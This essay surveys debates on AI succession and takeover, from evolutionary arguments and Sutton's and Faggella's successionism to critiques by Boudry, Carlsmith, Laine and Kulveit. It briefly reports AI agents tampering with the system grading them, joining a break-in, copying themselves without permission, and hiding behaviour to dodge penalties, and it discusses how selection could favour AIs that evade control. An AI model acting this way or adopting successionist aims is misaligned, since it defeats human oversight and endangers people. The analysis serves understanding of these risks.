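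He presents all this as a danger. He finds it alarming that Larry Page and Jürgen Schmidhuber welcome an AI takeover, and he argues, much as Huxley did, that evolution is not a force for good. Evolution might not even be good for the AIs, which could end up in endless conflict with each other. His remedies include better training objectives, an "artificial conscience" that blocks harmful actions, tools for inspecting what happens inside a model, and a coalition of AIs that would stop any single AI from seizing power. He also wants regulation like that of aviation, and cooperation between countries and companies to reduce competition. He expects each measure to have flaws, so he wants to use many at once.

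His most contentious advice is to give AIs no rights for the next several decades, so that people stay free to decide which ones spread. This could be very unfair to any AIs that turned out to be moral patients, which is presumably why he also advises against building AIs that can suffer. Despite his paper's title, he doesn't think replacement is inevitable, and wrote that "it is possible to escape and thwart Darwinian logic".

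### What a 5% advantage does

Suppose a selfish variant makes up 1% of all AI copies and spreads 5% faster per generation than the rest. At the start there is one selfish copy for every 99 others, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. After 100 generations it is

(1/99) × 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.33,

which means that about 57% of all copies are selfish. After 200 generations the figure is over 99%. Few people would notice at first, because after 20 generations the variant is still below 3%.

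If people find and delete a share *c* of the selfish copies each generation, the ratio changes by a factor of 1.05 × (1 − *c*) instead. This is less than 1 whenever *c* is above 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%. If people delete 5%, the variant slowly disappears. If they delete 4%, it still spreads, but takes 577 generations to reach half the population instead of 95.

Natural selection doesn't make any particular winner inevitable, because people can change what gets copied most. But an effort that falls slightly short only delays the spread of selfish copies, and the delay may be brief because software generations can be very short. The dispute is about whether people can recognize those copies and keep removing enough of them.

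### Domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think people are already doing something like this. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), they accept that AIs meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. But they note that dogs do too, and that breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. They think Hendrycks starts from natural selection in this broad sense, which includes breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

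Boudry and Friederich borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, small random changes pass from parents to offspring, and nobody chooses the survivors. In AI development, by contrast, engineers make large, deliberate changes, companies copy ideas from competitors as well as from their own older models, and people decide which systems to release. AIs would "go feral", like escaped farm animals, only if they began to reproduce without human control. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be gravely dangerous.

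They also deny that competition always makes technology less safe. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators insist on it and accidents are expensive. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed Pan Am's poor security, legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its developers don't fully understand how it works, but breeders changed their animals for thousands of years without understanding genetics.

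This is a good reply to the claim that competition must breed selfish AIs, but it is only partly reassuring. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since an army could breed AIs to kill. They also expect that superintelligent AIs would direct their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. Natural selection would then no longer drive the process, but people who lost control to such AIs would be no better off.

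### Breeders, ecosystems and Tierra

In April 2026, evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and AI researcher Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). *Evolvable AI* separates breeder scenarios, in which humans choose what gets copied, from ecosystem scenarios, in which nobody does. Eörs Szathmáry is an authority on major transitions, which are rare changes in what evolves or how information is passed on, such as the step from single cells to bodies. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, he warned that AI could bring about another such transition, in which it replaces or at least dominates humans.

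One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation by the biologist Thomas Ray. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes a block of computer memory with room for 60,000 instructions. He started it with an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Ray set no goal for the program's descendants, which varied through occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time.

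Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Ray found that one, with only 45 instructions, could not reproduce alone because it had no copying code. It searched nearby memory, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away, for the copying code of an 80-instruction program and ran that code. Hosts that were immune to parasites evolved later, as did "hyper-parasites" that stole from others. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware Messenger.

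Tierra is good evidence that exploitation can arise without a designer or intelligence, but weaker evidence that it would arise easily on ordinary computers. Ray had to invent a special machine language because almost any random change breaks a program written in a normal one. Neural networks tolerate small changes much better, so this barrier may be lower for AI.

### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

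Müller and colleagues think even the breeder scenario could go wrong. People bred animals for traits such as milk or wool, and a cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping. But developers breed AIs for intelligence, which is what lets humans control other species. Imperfect control also selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In the example above, deleting 6% of the selfish copies each generation makes the variant shrink. But a mutant that avoids a quarter of these deletions loses only 4.5% of its copies, so it grows.

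Boudry answered in a PNAS letter and, at greater length, in an essay. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that chess computers have far surpassed people without becoming any harder to control. He argues that a drive to dominate has to come from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Müller and colleagues had objected that when anyone can download and modify an AI, nobody controls its breeding. Boudry replied that medieval dogs had thousands of breeders too. If some AIs did go feral, he expects obedient AIs to hunt them in a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

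The chess comparison isn't very convincing, because AI agents that write code and use the internet meet situations in which getting around people would help them succeed, and a chess program never does. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a 2026 OpenAI test in which about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in breaking into the AI company Hugging Face. This shows that AIs can slip out of control without thousands of generations in the wild, though it doesn't refute Boudry's account of evolution, because the behavior wasn't a product of blind selection.

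In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that testers can judge a complex AI only by its behavior, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They added that, in tests, AI systems have already copied themselves without permission. Because society could collapse, they want to act before the danger is certain.

Boudry objected in *What Does AI Want?* that such precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power kept people burning coal. Yet he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides disagree more about how close the danger is than about what to do. To find out how close it is, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* checking whether each system can copy itself, pass on changes, produce variation, come under selection and reach the outside world.

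### Needing each other

Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need them. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT tested this idea with a mathematical model and found that needing people isn't enough to make AIs helpful. If helpful AIs make people richer, selfish AIs can benefit from the extra human support without helping. Helping gives an AI an advantage only if people favor the AIs that help. In the model, people can do this by restoring helpful AIs first after a failure that hits many copies at once.

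Some invented numbers show how this works. A selfish line of AIs doubles every generation. A helpful line grows by a factor of only 1.9, because it spends some of its resources on people. Every tenth generation a crash hits both, and people restore half of the helpful copies but 1% of the selfish ones. Over ten generations,

selfish: 2⁹ × 0.01 ≈ 5
helpful: 1.9⁹ × 0.5 ≈ 161.

The helpful line wins easily. But if the selfish AIs learn to restore half of their own copies, their number grows 256-fold and they overtake it.

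Reciprocity can protect people for longer than Hendrycks's ravens suggest, but it fails if AIs stop needing help, as he argued. It also depends on people working out which AIs deserve restoring, and because everyone shares the benefit, everyone is tempted to leave that work to others. Lo and Zhao also found that selection can favor some helpfulness but too little for humans to survive, and that very harsh penalties can favor AIs that hide what they do. In their model, though, AIs that can't restore themselves can't drive people extinct, because they weaken as humans decline. Nobody has measured which of these cases is closest to the real world.

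*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) argues that humans and AIs could also come to depend on each other so much that they evolve as a unit. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the ancient fusion of two microbes that produced complex cells, and calls it speculative. A pair evolves as a unit only if it reproduces as one. In an earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey suggested that parents could copy the contents of their AI devices to devices that their children inherit.

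People use AI very differently now. They switch models whenever a better one comes out, and companies copy the models regardless of which users have children. The comparison with cells also gives reason to doubt that merging with AI would keep humans in charge. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago. They have survived, but human mitochondria keep only 37 genes and can't live on their own. Humans who merged with AI could also survive but lose their independence.

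### The argument from physics

Effective accelerationism began online in 2022. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos", helped write its founding principles, which draw on the work of another physicist, Jeremy England.

In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2013), England asked how much disorder, or entropy, something must produce in order to copy itself. At the scale of molecules, any process can also run backward, so a new copy could in principle fall back into its ingredients. If copying happens at rate *g* and this reversal at rate *δ*, the total entropy produced per copy is at least

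ln(*g*/*δ*),

measured in units of Boltzmann's constant. When copying is a million times as frequent as reversal, the minimum is about 14 units. Things that copy themselves quickly and rarely fall apart must therefore produce more entropy, much of it usually by giving off heat.

England later proposed "dissipative adaptation". Light or vibration can push matter into a new arrangement, and if the energy then escapes as heat, the matter can't easily go back. Over time, the matter may end up in arrangements that absorb that kind of energy well, as if designed to. But this doesn't always happen. In a 2021 experiment that England worked on, small robots with flapping arms tended to settle into patterns in which they jostled each other least.

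Verdon's movement goes much further, holding that thermodynamics favors civilizations that capture and use more and more energy, and that people should follow this "will of the universe". It claims no particular loyalty to biological life. But England's formula gives the minimum heat a system must release when it copies itself, which is not a reason to make copies.

Giving off heat does not reliably lead to intelligence either. A candle releases about 80 watts, roughly as much as a person at rest. If two computers do the same work, the less efficient one gives off more heat. Intelligence has helped people find new energy, such as coal that would otherwise have stayed underground, but it has also helped them use less, for example by inventing insulation.

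The step from intelligence to replacing humans is even weaker. Entropy increases in every possible future, including those in which people keep AI as a tool or never build it. A human civilization could also keep increasing its energy use by building more solar panels. The accelerationists' case for replacement therefore depends on competition between humans and machines, which again raises the questions about who controls the copying.

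The British philosopher Nick Land had put competition at the center of his account in the 1990s. In *Machinic Desire* (1993), he described capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that builds itself out of its enemy's resources, and in *Meltdown* (1994) he predicted that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Without the science fiction, his argument is that markets reward whatever increases profit, owners reinvest the profit in more machinery, and people count only while they are useful. This is close to Bostrom's 2004 scenario of competition without enjoyment, but Land seemed to relish the prospect.

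Land was right that markets can produce results nobody chose. But markets depend on laws, courts and customers, and people have banned very profitable things before, including the slave trade. His prediction needs a reason why people would lose the power to do this. They might lose it if AIs could replace workers, buyers and police, but then the prediction depends on what AI will be able to do and whether people let it, not on the nature of capital.

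The accelerationists also campaign against regulating AI, which is odd if the outcome is certain. They could answer that regulation only changes how soon the takeover happens. But if people can delay it by ten years, the accelerationists would have to explain why people couldn't delay it again.

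## Whether people should welcome AI successors, 2023–2026

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, argues that succession by AI is inevitable and that people should be glad of it. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, and shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for that work. In 2023 he recorded a talk called "AI Succession" for a conference in Shanghai, and in announcing it he said that people should prepare for the inevitable succession but not fear it. According to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said at a Toronto conference that year that some AIs might be more like citizens than tools, and that it would be unethical to treat powerful ones as slaves. The abstract of his February 2026 lecture in Los Angeles, *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026),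 called AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe".

### Sutton's four steps

Sutton made his argument in a September 2025 podcast interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, and in a Shanghai speech that month, summarized in Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). He starts from the premise that no government or organization runs the world and that people don't agree on how it should be run. This is true, but people can stop a technology without agreeing on much else. Countries with very different governments signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol and phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be harder to stop, because it is worth far more money and a country that cheated could gain a lot. A lasting ban therefore looks unlikely, but not impossible.

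Next, Sutton says that researchers will eventually understand intelligence. His argument doesn't really need this, since companies already build capable AIs without fully understanding them. He has a low opinion of today's language models, and he told an audience at the National University of Singapore that superintelligent agents were several decades away (NUS, *Experience beats knowledge*, 2025). Given what those models have since achieved in mathematics, he may have been too cautious.

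Sutton then says that researchers won't stop at human level. This seems likely if they get that far. The program AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, and AlphaZero, which learned without any human games, then beat AlphaGo. Human ability wasn't a natural stopping point in Go, and there's no obvious reason it would be one elsewhere. People could still decide to stop there, but that would take the kind of agreement he thinks they can't reach.

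Finally, Sutton says that the most intelligent beings will inevitably gain resources and power. Like Turing, he gives no reason for this, and among humans it is often false. For example, the physicists at Los Alamos didn't get to decide what to do with the bomb. Comparing species supports Sutton better, since people decide what happens to chimpanzees. But people build and train AIs and own the buildings they run in, and chimpanzees never had that kind of control over people. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google objected in Toronto that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That seems wrong if animals count, because people wiped out the dodo and the passenger pigeon. A better objection is that AIs will at first have only the power people give them. Sutton could reply that people will keep giving them more, as companies do in Dan Hendrycks's scenario, and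 this may well happen.

Even if all four steps of Sutton's argument hold, the successors need not be AIs. Sutton told Patel that succession would be to "digital intelligence or augmented humans", so they could be people who had improved their own minds. The steps also don't imply human extinction, since a species can survive without a say in how the world is run, as hundreds of millions of dogs do.

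### Sutton's reasons to be glad

Patel accepted all four steps but asked why anyone should be happy about the result. One of Sutton's reasons is that the universe is moving from replication to design. He ranks this change among the great stages of its history, after the formation of stars and planets and the origin of life. Parents can make a new intelligent being, but they can't explain how its intelligence works. Sutton argues that designers would understand the minds they made and could therefore change them in new ways and at different speeds.

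This doesn't describe today's AI very well. Developers train a model and then test it to find out what it can do, which is more like raising an animal than designing a bridge. Replication would also continue, because AIs are easier to copy than anything alive. In the same interview, Sutton imagined an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn about different subjects and then absorbs what they learned. He warned that the returning information could contain viruses or hidden goals and destroy the original mind.

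Sutton also thinks that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that calling them family wouldn't settle much, because Nazis were human too and we'd still be very worried about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that he was open to change because the world is in a pretty bad state. Patel replied that a Russian who was tired of the tsar should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind. Patel wanted people to treat AIs as good parents treat children, by teaching them values like honesty without planning their lives.

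Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but he accepted the idea of general principles and added that any change should be voluntary. That condition is a bigger concession than he made it sound, because succession would affect everyone alive, and nobody has asked them. If most people said no, he would have to give up either succession or the requirement that it be voluntary.

His other main reason is political: he fears that the authorities in charge would abuse their power. He said in Singapore that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", and he would rather have people and AIs with different goals cooperate freely. The danger is real, since strict rules could leave a government or a few companies in sole charge of the most powerful technology. But cooperation between people works partly because no single person is strong enough to ignore everyone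 else. If power goes to the most intelligent, as Sutton argues, a few AIs could end up with more central control than any regulator has ever had.

Sutton makes a similar point by asking whether parents would want a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* takes the comparison from a Wall Street Journal essay, though the "secretly" in its title doesn't apply to Sutton, who says all this in public. Most parents wouldn't want the button, but a badly behaved child can do only so much harm, and the police and courts deal with adults who go wrong. It isn't clear who could do that for a superintelligence.

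### Hanson, Carlsmith and fear of the other

The economist Robin Hanson, who calls AIs our mind children, thinks much of the opposition to them is prejudice. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, which Panickssery (2023) excerpts, he asked why people are so willing to "other" AIs, or treat them as an alien group. He answered that some people recoil from the idea of a metal mind, and that the remaining reason is fear of change, because people who don't know what future AIs will be like imagine the worst. Hanson has also argued that our human descendants would have values we'd find strange, and he thinks that if we can accept that in them, we should accept it in AIs.

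One of Hanson's readers replied that AIs would be descendants of almost no one. If a single family from one culture were going to be the ancestors of everybody on Earth, most other people would mind, even though the descendants would be human. Hanson also complained in Quillette that fear had held back nuclear energy, genetic engineering and flying cars, and said that a few more accidents would have been worth it. That attitude to risk is easier to accept for ordinary inventions than for AI successors, because people can learn from a flying car crash but may not get the chance to learn from putting the wrong successor in charge.

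The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took Hanson's charge seriously in "Otherness and control in the age of AGI" (2024), a series of essays on how to treat minds unlike our own. In one essay, *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, he agreed that people who worry about AI are afraid of an uncontrolled other. He also noted an awkward symmetry in Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of the danger, in which humans and AIs both want control of the universe. But he doubted that fearing an other is always the bad kind of othering.

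Carlsmith began the series with Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among Alaska's grizzly bears and loved them, until one killed and ate him. Treadwell was right that bears deserve kindness but wrong to expect it in return. Carlsmith thinks that AIs may be moral patients too, and that people should be prepared to live alongside AIs whose values they don't share. But he objects to AIs killing people and taking what belongs to them. That would be just as wrong if humans did it, so the objection doesn't depend on prejudice against machines.

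This answers Hanson fairly well, but it doesn't settle how much of the future AIs should get. In a Stanford lecture summing up the series, Carlsmith called it more of a meditation than a focused thesis. He was more definite in Faggella's podcast episode *Joe Carlsmith*, where his preferred "successor" is a wiser human civilization that uses AIs as tools for clearer thinking. That fits badly with his concern for the AIs, because if their interests count, people can't treat them merely as tools.

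### Could anyone check that a successor is worthy?

Daniel Faggella, the market researcher who hosts that podcast, says the moral aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". This definition comes from a Wired report that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpts. Most possible AIs would not meet it, so Faggella isn't asking people to give way to whatever the companies build.

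Faggella's two main criteria for a successor are that it be conscious and that it keep expanding its "potentia", his word for the full range of abilities that a living thing uses to survive and act. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and suggests that AI might carry the flame much further, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

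At present nobody can check whether an AI is conscious. Language models learn from billions of pages written by people with feelings, so a model would probably talk about having feelings whether or not it had any. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on being a living organism, and that conscious AI is unlikely on the current path. Many other researchers think the right computation would be enough. Until somebody settles this, nobody can rule out that AI successors would be like Nick Bostrom's "mindless outsourcers", with no conscious experience.

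Potentia would be easier to check, because testers can measure whether an AI's abilities are growing, but they would also see that growth in an AI bent on conquest. Neither criterion alone requires the successor to be kind or even to enjoy its life. Relying on people's glad consent is also a problem, because an AI that wanted to take over could behave perfectly until it did, and a persuasive one could make people glad to step down whether or not it deserved to replace them.

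*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), proposes giving AIs most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. It prefers AIs whose values change as they reflect. This plan faces the same difficulty, because if the values keep changing after the tests, the AI may no longer hold the values people approved.

Even if an AI met Faggella's standard, that alone wouldn't justify replacing humanity. The cosmologist Martin Rees describes humanity as a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence in Faggella's *Martin Rees*, an episode whose title includes the words "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks in *Superhuman Moral Standing* whether some future being's life could matter more than a human's, as a human's life matters more than a frog's. One candidate is a machine that can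 feel far more pleasure than any person, and such a machine may be possible. But someone who would save a human before a frog doesn't conclude that humans should replace all the frogs. The universe has a lot of room, so to justify replacement Faggella would have to show that the successor can't flourish unless humans go.

### Plastic forests

Rudolf Laine, a writer on AI, distinguishes two things people might give up. In "control successionism", AIs steer the future instead of humans. In "experiential successionism", no humans are left to experience anything, and the world matters because of the AIs' experiences. Laine finds mild forms of the first reasonable, such as using incorruptible AIs in government. He objects to the idea that people should have no say in their own world, and even more to a world without human experience.

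Laine compares the successionist to someone who meets you in a forest and offers to replace it with plastic plants and drones. When you say you like how real plants smell and rustle, the visitor promises plastic ones that smell and rustle more. Laine thinks the same thing happens when people decide that the real source of value is complexity or some other scientific quantity. On one standard measure, complexity is highest in random noise, and nobody wants a universe full of that. He suspects that "potentia" only hides the problem behind a new word.

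Several readers thought he had made his argument too easy for himself. One described a much better forest, with redwood-sized trees that grew their own handholds, plenty of wildlife and no mosquitoes, and said that many existing forests would be well worth trading for it. The same reader imagined a future person who, without trying to maximize anything, finds a particular AI kinder and wiser than any child they might have and chooses it as their descendant. Another reader felt no more attached to humans 10,000 years from now than to an AI civilization, since neither was likely to share the reader's values.

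These are good objections to the plastic plants. They show that a successor could be an improvement by ordinary human standards, without any strange theory of value. But the better forest appeals to us partly because we'd be there to walk in it and could object if it went wrong. Somebody who chooses an AI over having children decides only for one family, while succession would mean deciding for everyone.

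Laine's own remedy, that people may defend their place in the universe without justifying it in objective terms, is less convincing. As one reader pointed out, the founders of AI companies could say the same about their work, and so could the AIs. Carlsmith's rule against killing people and taking their things works better because it protects both humans and AIs.

### Other ways to lose humanity

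The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the label "AI successionism" draws attention to only one route to human extinction. Some people in Silicon Valley reject autonomous AI successors but want to become "posthuman" themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres calls them pro-extinctionists too. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain so that someone can digitize it.

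Torres distinguishes a "coexistence view", on which posthumans and ordinary humans live side by side, from a "replacement view", on which posthumans take over completely. Torres thinks coexistence wouldn't last, because posthumans would have no use for people who were taking up space and resources. That may be right, and Moravec and Minsky's plans for merger had the same problem with people who declined to merge. But Torres uses this prediction to describe what other people want. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, and also that they carry risks. He could be naive about what would happen to people who weren't uploaded without wanting them to die out.

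### How many people think this?

The evidence here is anecdotal and comes mostly from people who went looking for successionists. About 100 guests attended Faggella's symposium in San Francisco in 2025. That September he held another, by invitation only, at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, and that one researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if humans died out, because he thought the human spirit would live on in AIs that had learned from human writing. But not everyone there accepted the label "successionist", and some hoped to keep a version of humanity going.

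Vox concludes that the view isn't fringe. But Faggella told a guest who wanted AI to remain a tool that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with the guest. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whom Landymore quotes, thinks that few people hold the view but that they have great influence. That may be the best guess available, but none of these reports shows what share of AI researchers agree with Faggella. Torres doesn't show this either, and his claim that roughly all 8.3 billion people on Earth don't want AI to take over isn't based on a count.

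A single post can also be hard to classify. On October 5, 2026, Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and loads its main software. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects the reactions to the post. The AI critic Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a company Musk has sued, took the post to mean that people are building a successor species.

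The post marks a change of tone for Musk, who says he argued with Larry Page in defense of humanity. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped people were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence, but that this looked increasingly probable. He now describes the same role as a success. He didn't write that humans should disappear, however, and a bootloader normally stays on the computer after startup.

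Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, can also be mistaken for a successionist. He said in May 2023 that humanity might be just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence, but he was describing an outcome he feared. He thought that digital minds could not have evolved on their own, and that they might keep people around for a while to run the power stations. In 2025 he said he wanted developers to give AIs something like a mother's instincts, so that they would care for people even after becoming much smarter than them.

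The AI researcher Jan Kulveit has tried to explain why successionism spreads. He argues that many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, and find it uncomfortable to believe both that they are good people and that their work may kill everyone. Successionism removes this discomfort by presenting the disaster as a noble achievement. It can also console people who are sad that machines may soon do everything better than they can. Kulveit suggests that AIs now spread a softer version, because chatbot personas that talk about partnership and their own consciousness are good at keeping people's attention.

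Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but this explanation doesn't show that it is. One reader observed that you could tell the same kind of story about people who fear AI, who may enjoy feeling that they know a terrible secret. Kulveit replied that hardly any philosophers endorse successionism, so it probably doesn't spread through good arguments. His theory predicts that the tension should be greatest among those who work closest to advanced AI. If he's right, successionism should be more common inside the leading laboratories than among computer scientists who know just as much about AI but don't build it. An anonymous survey of both groups could test this.
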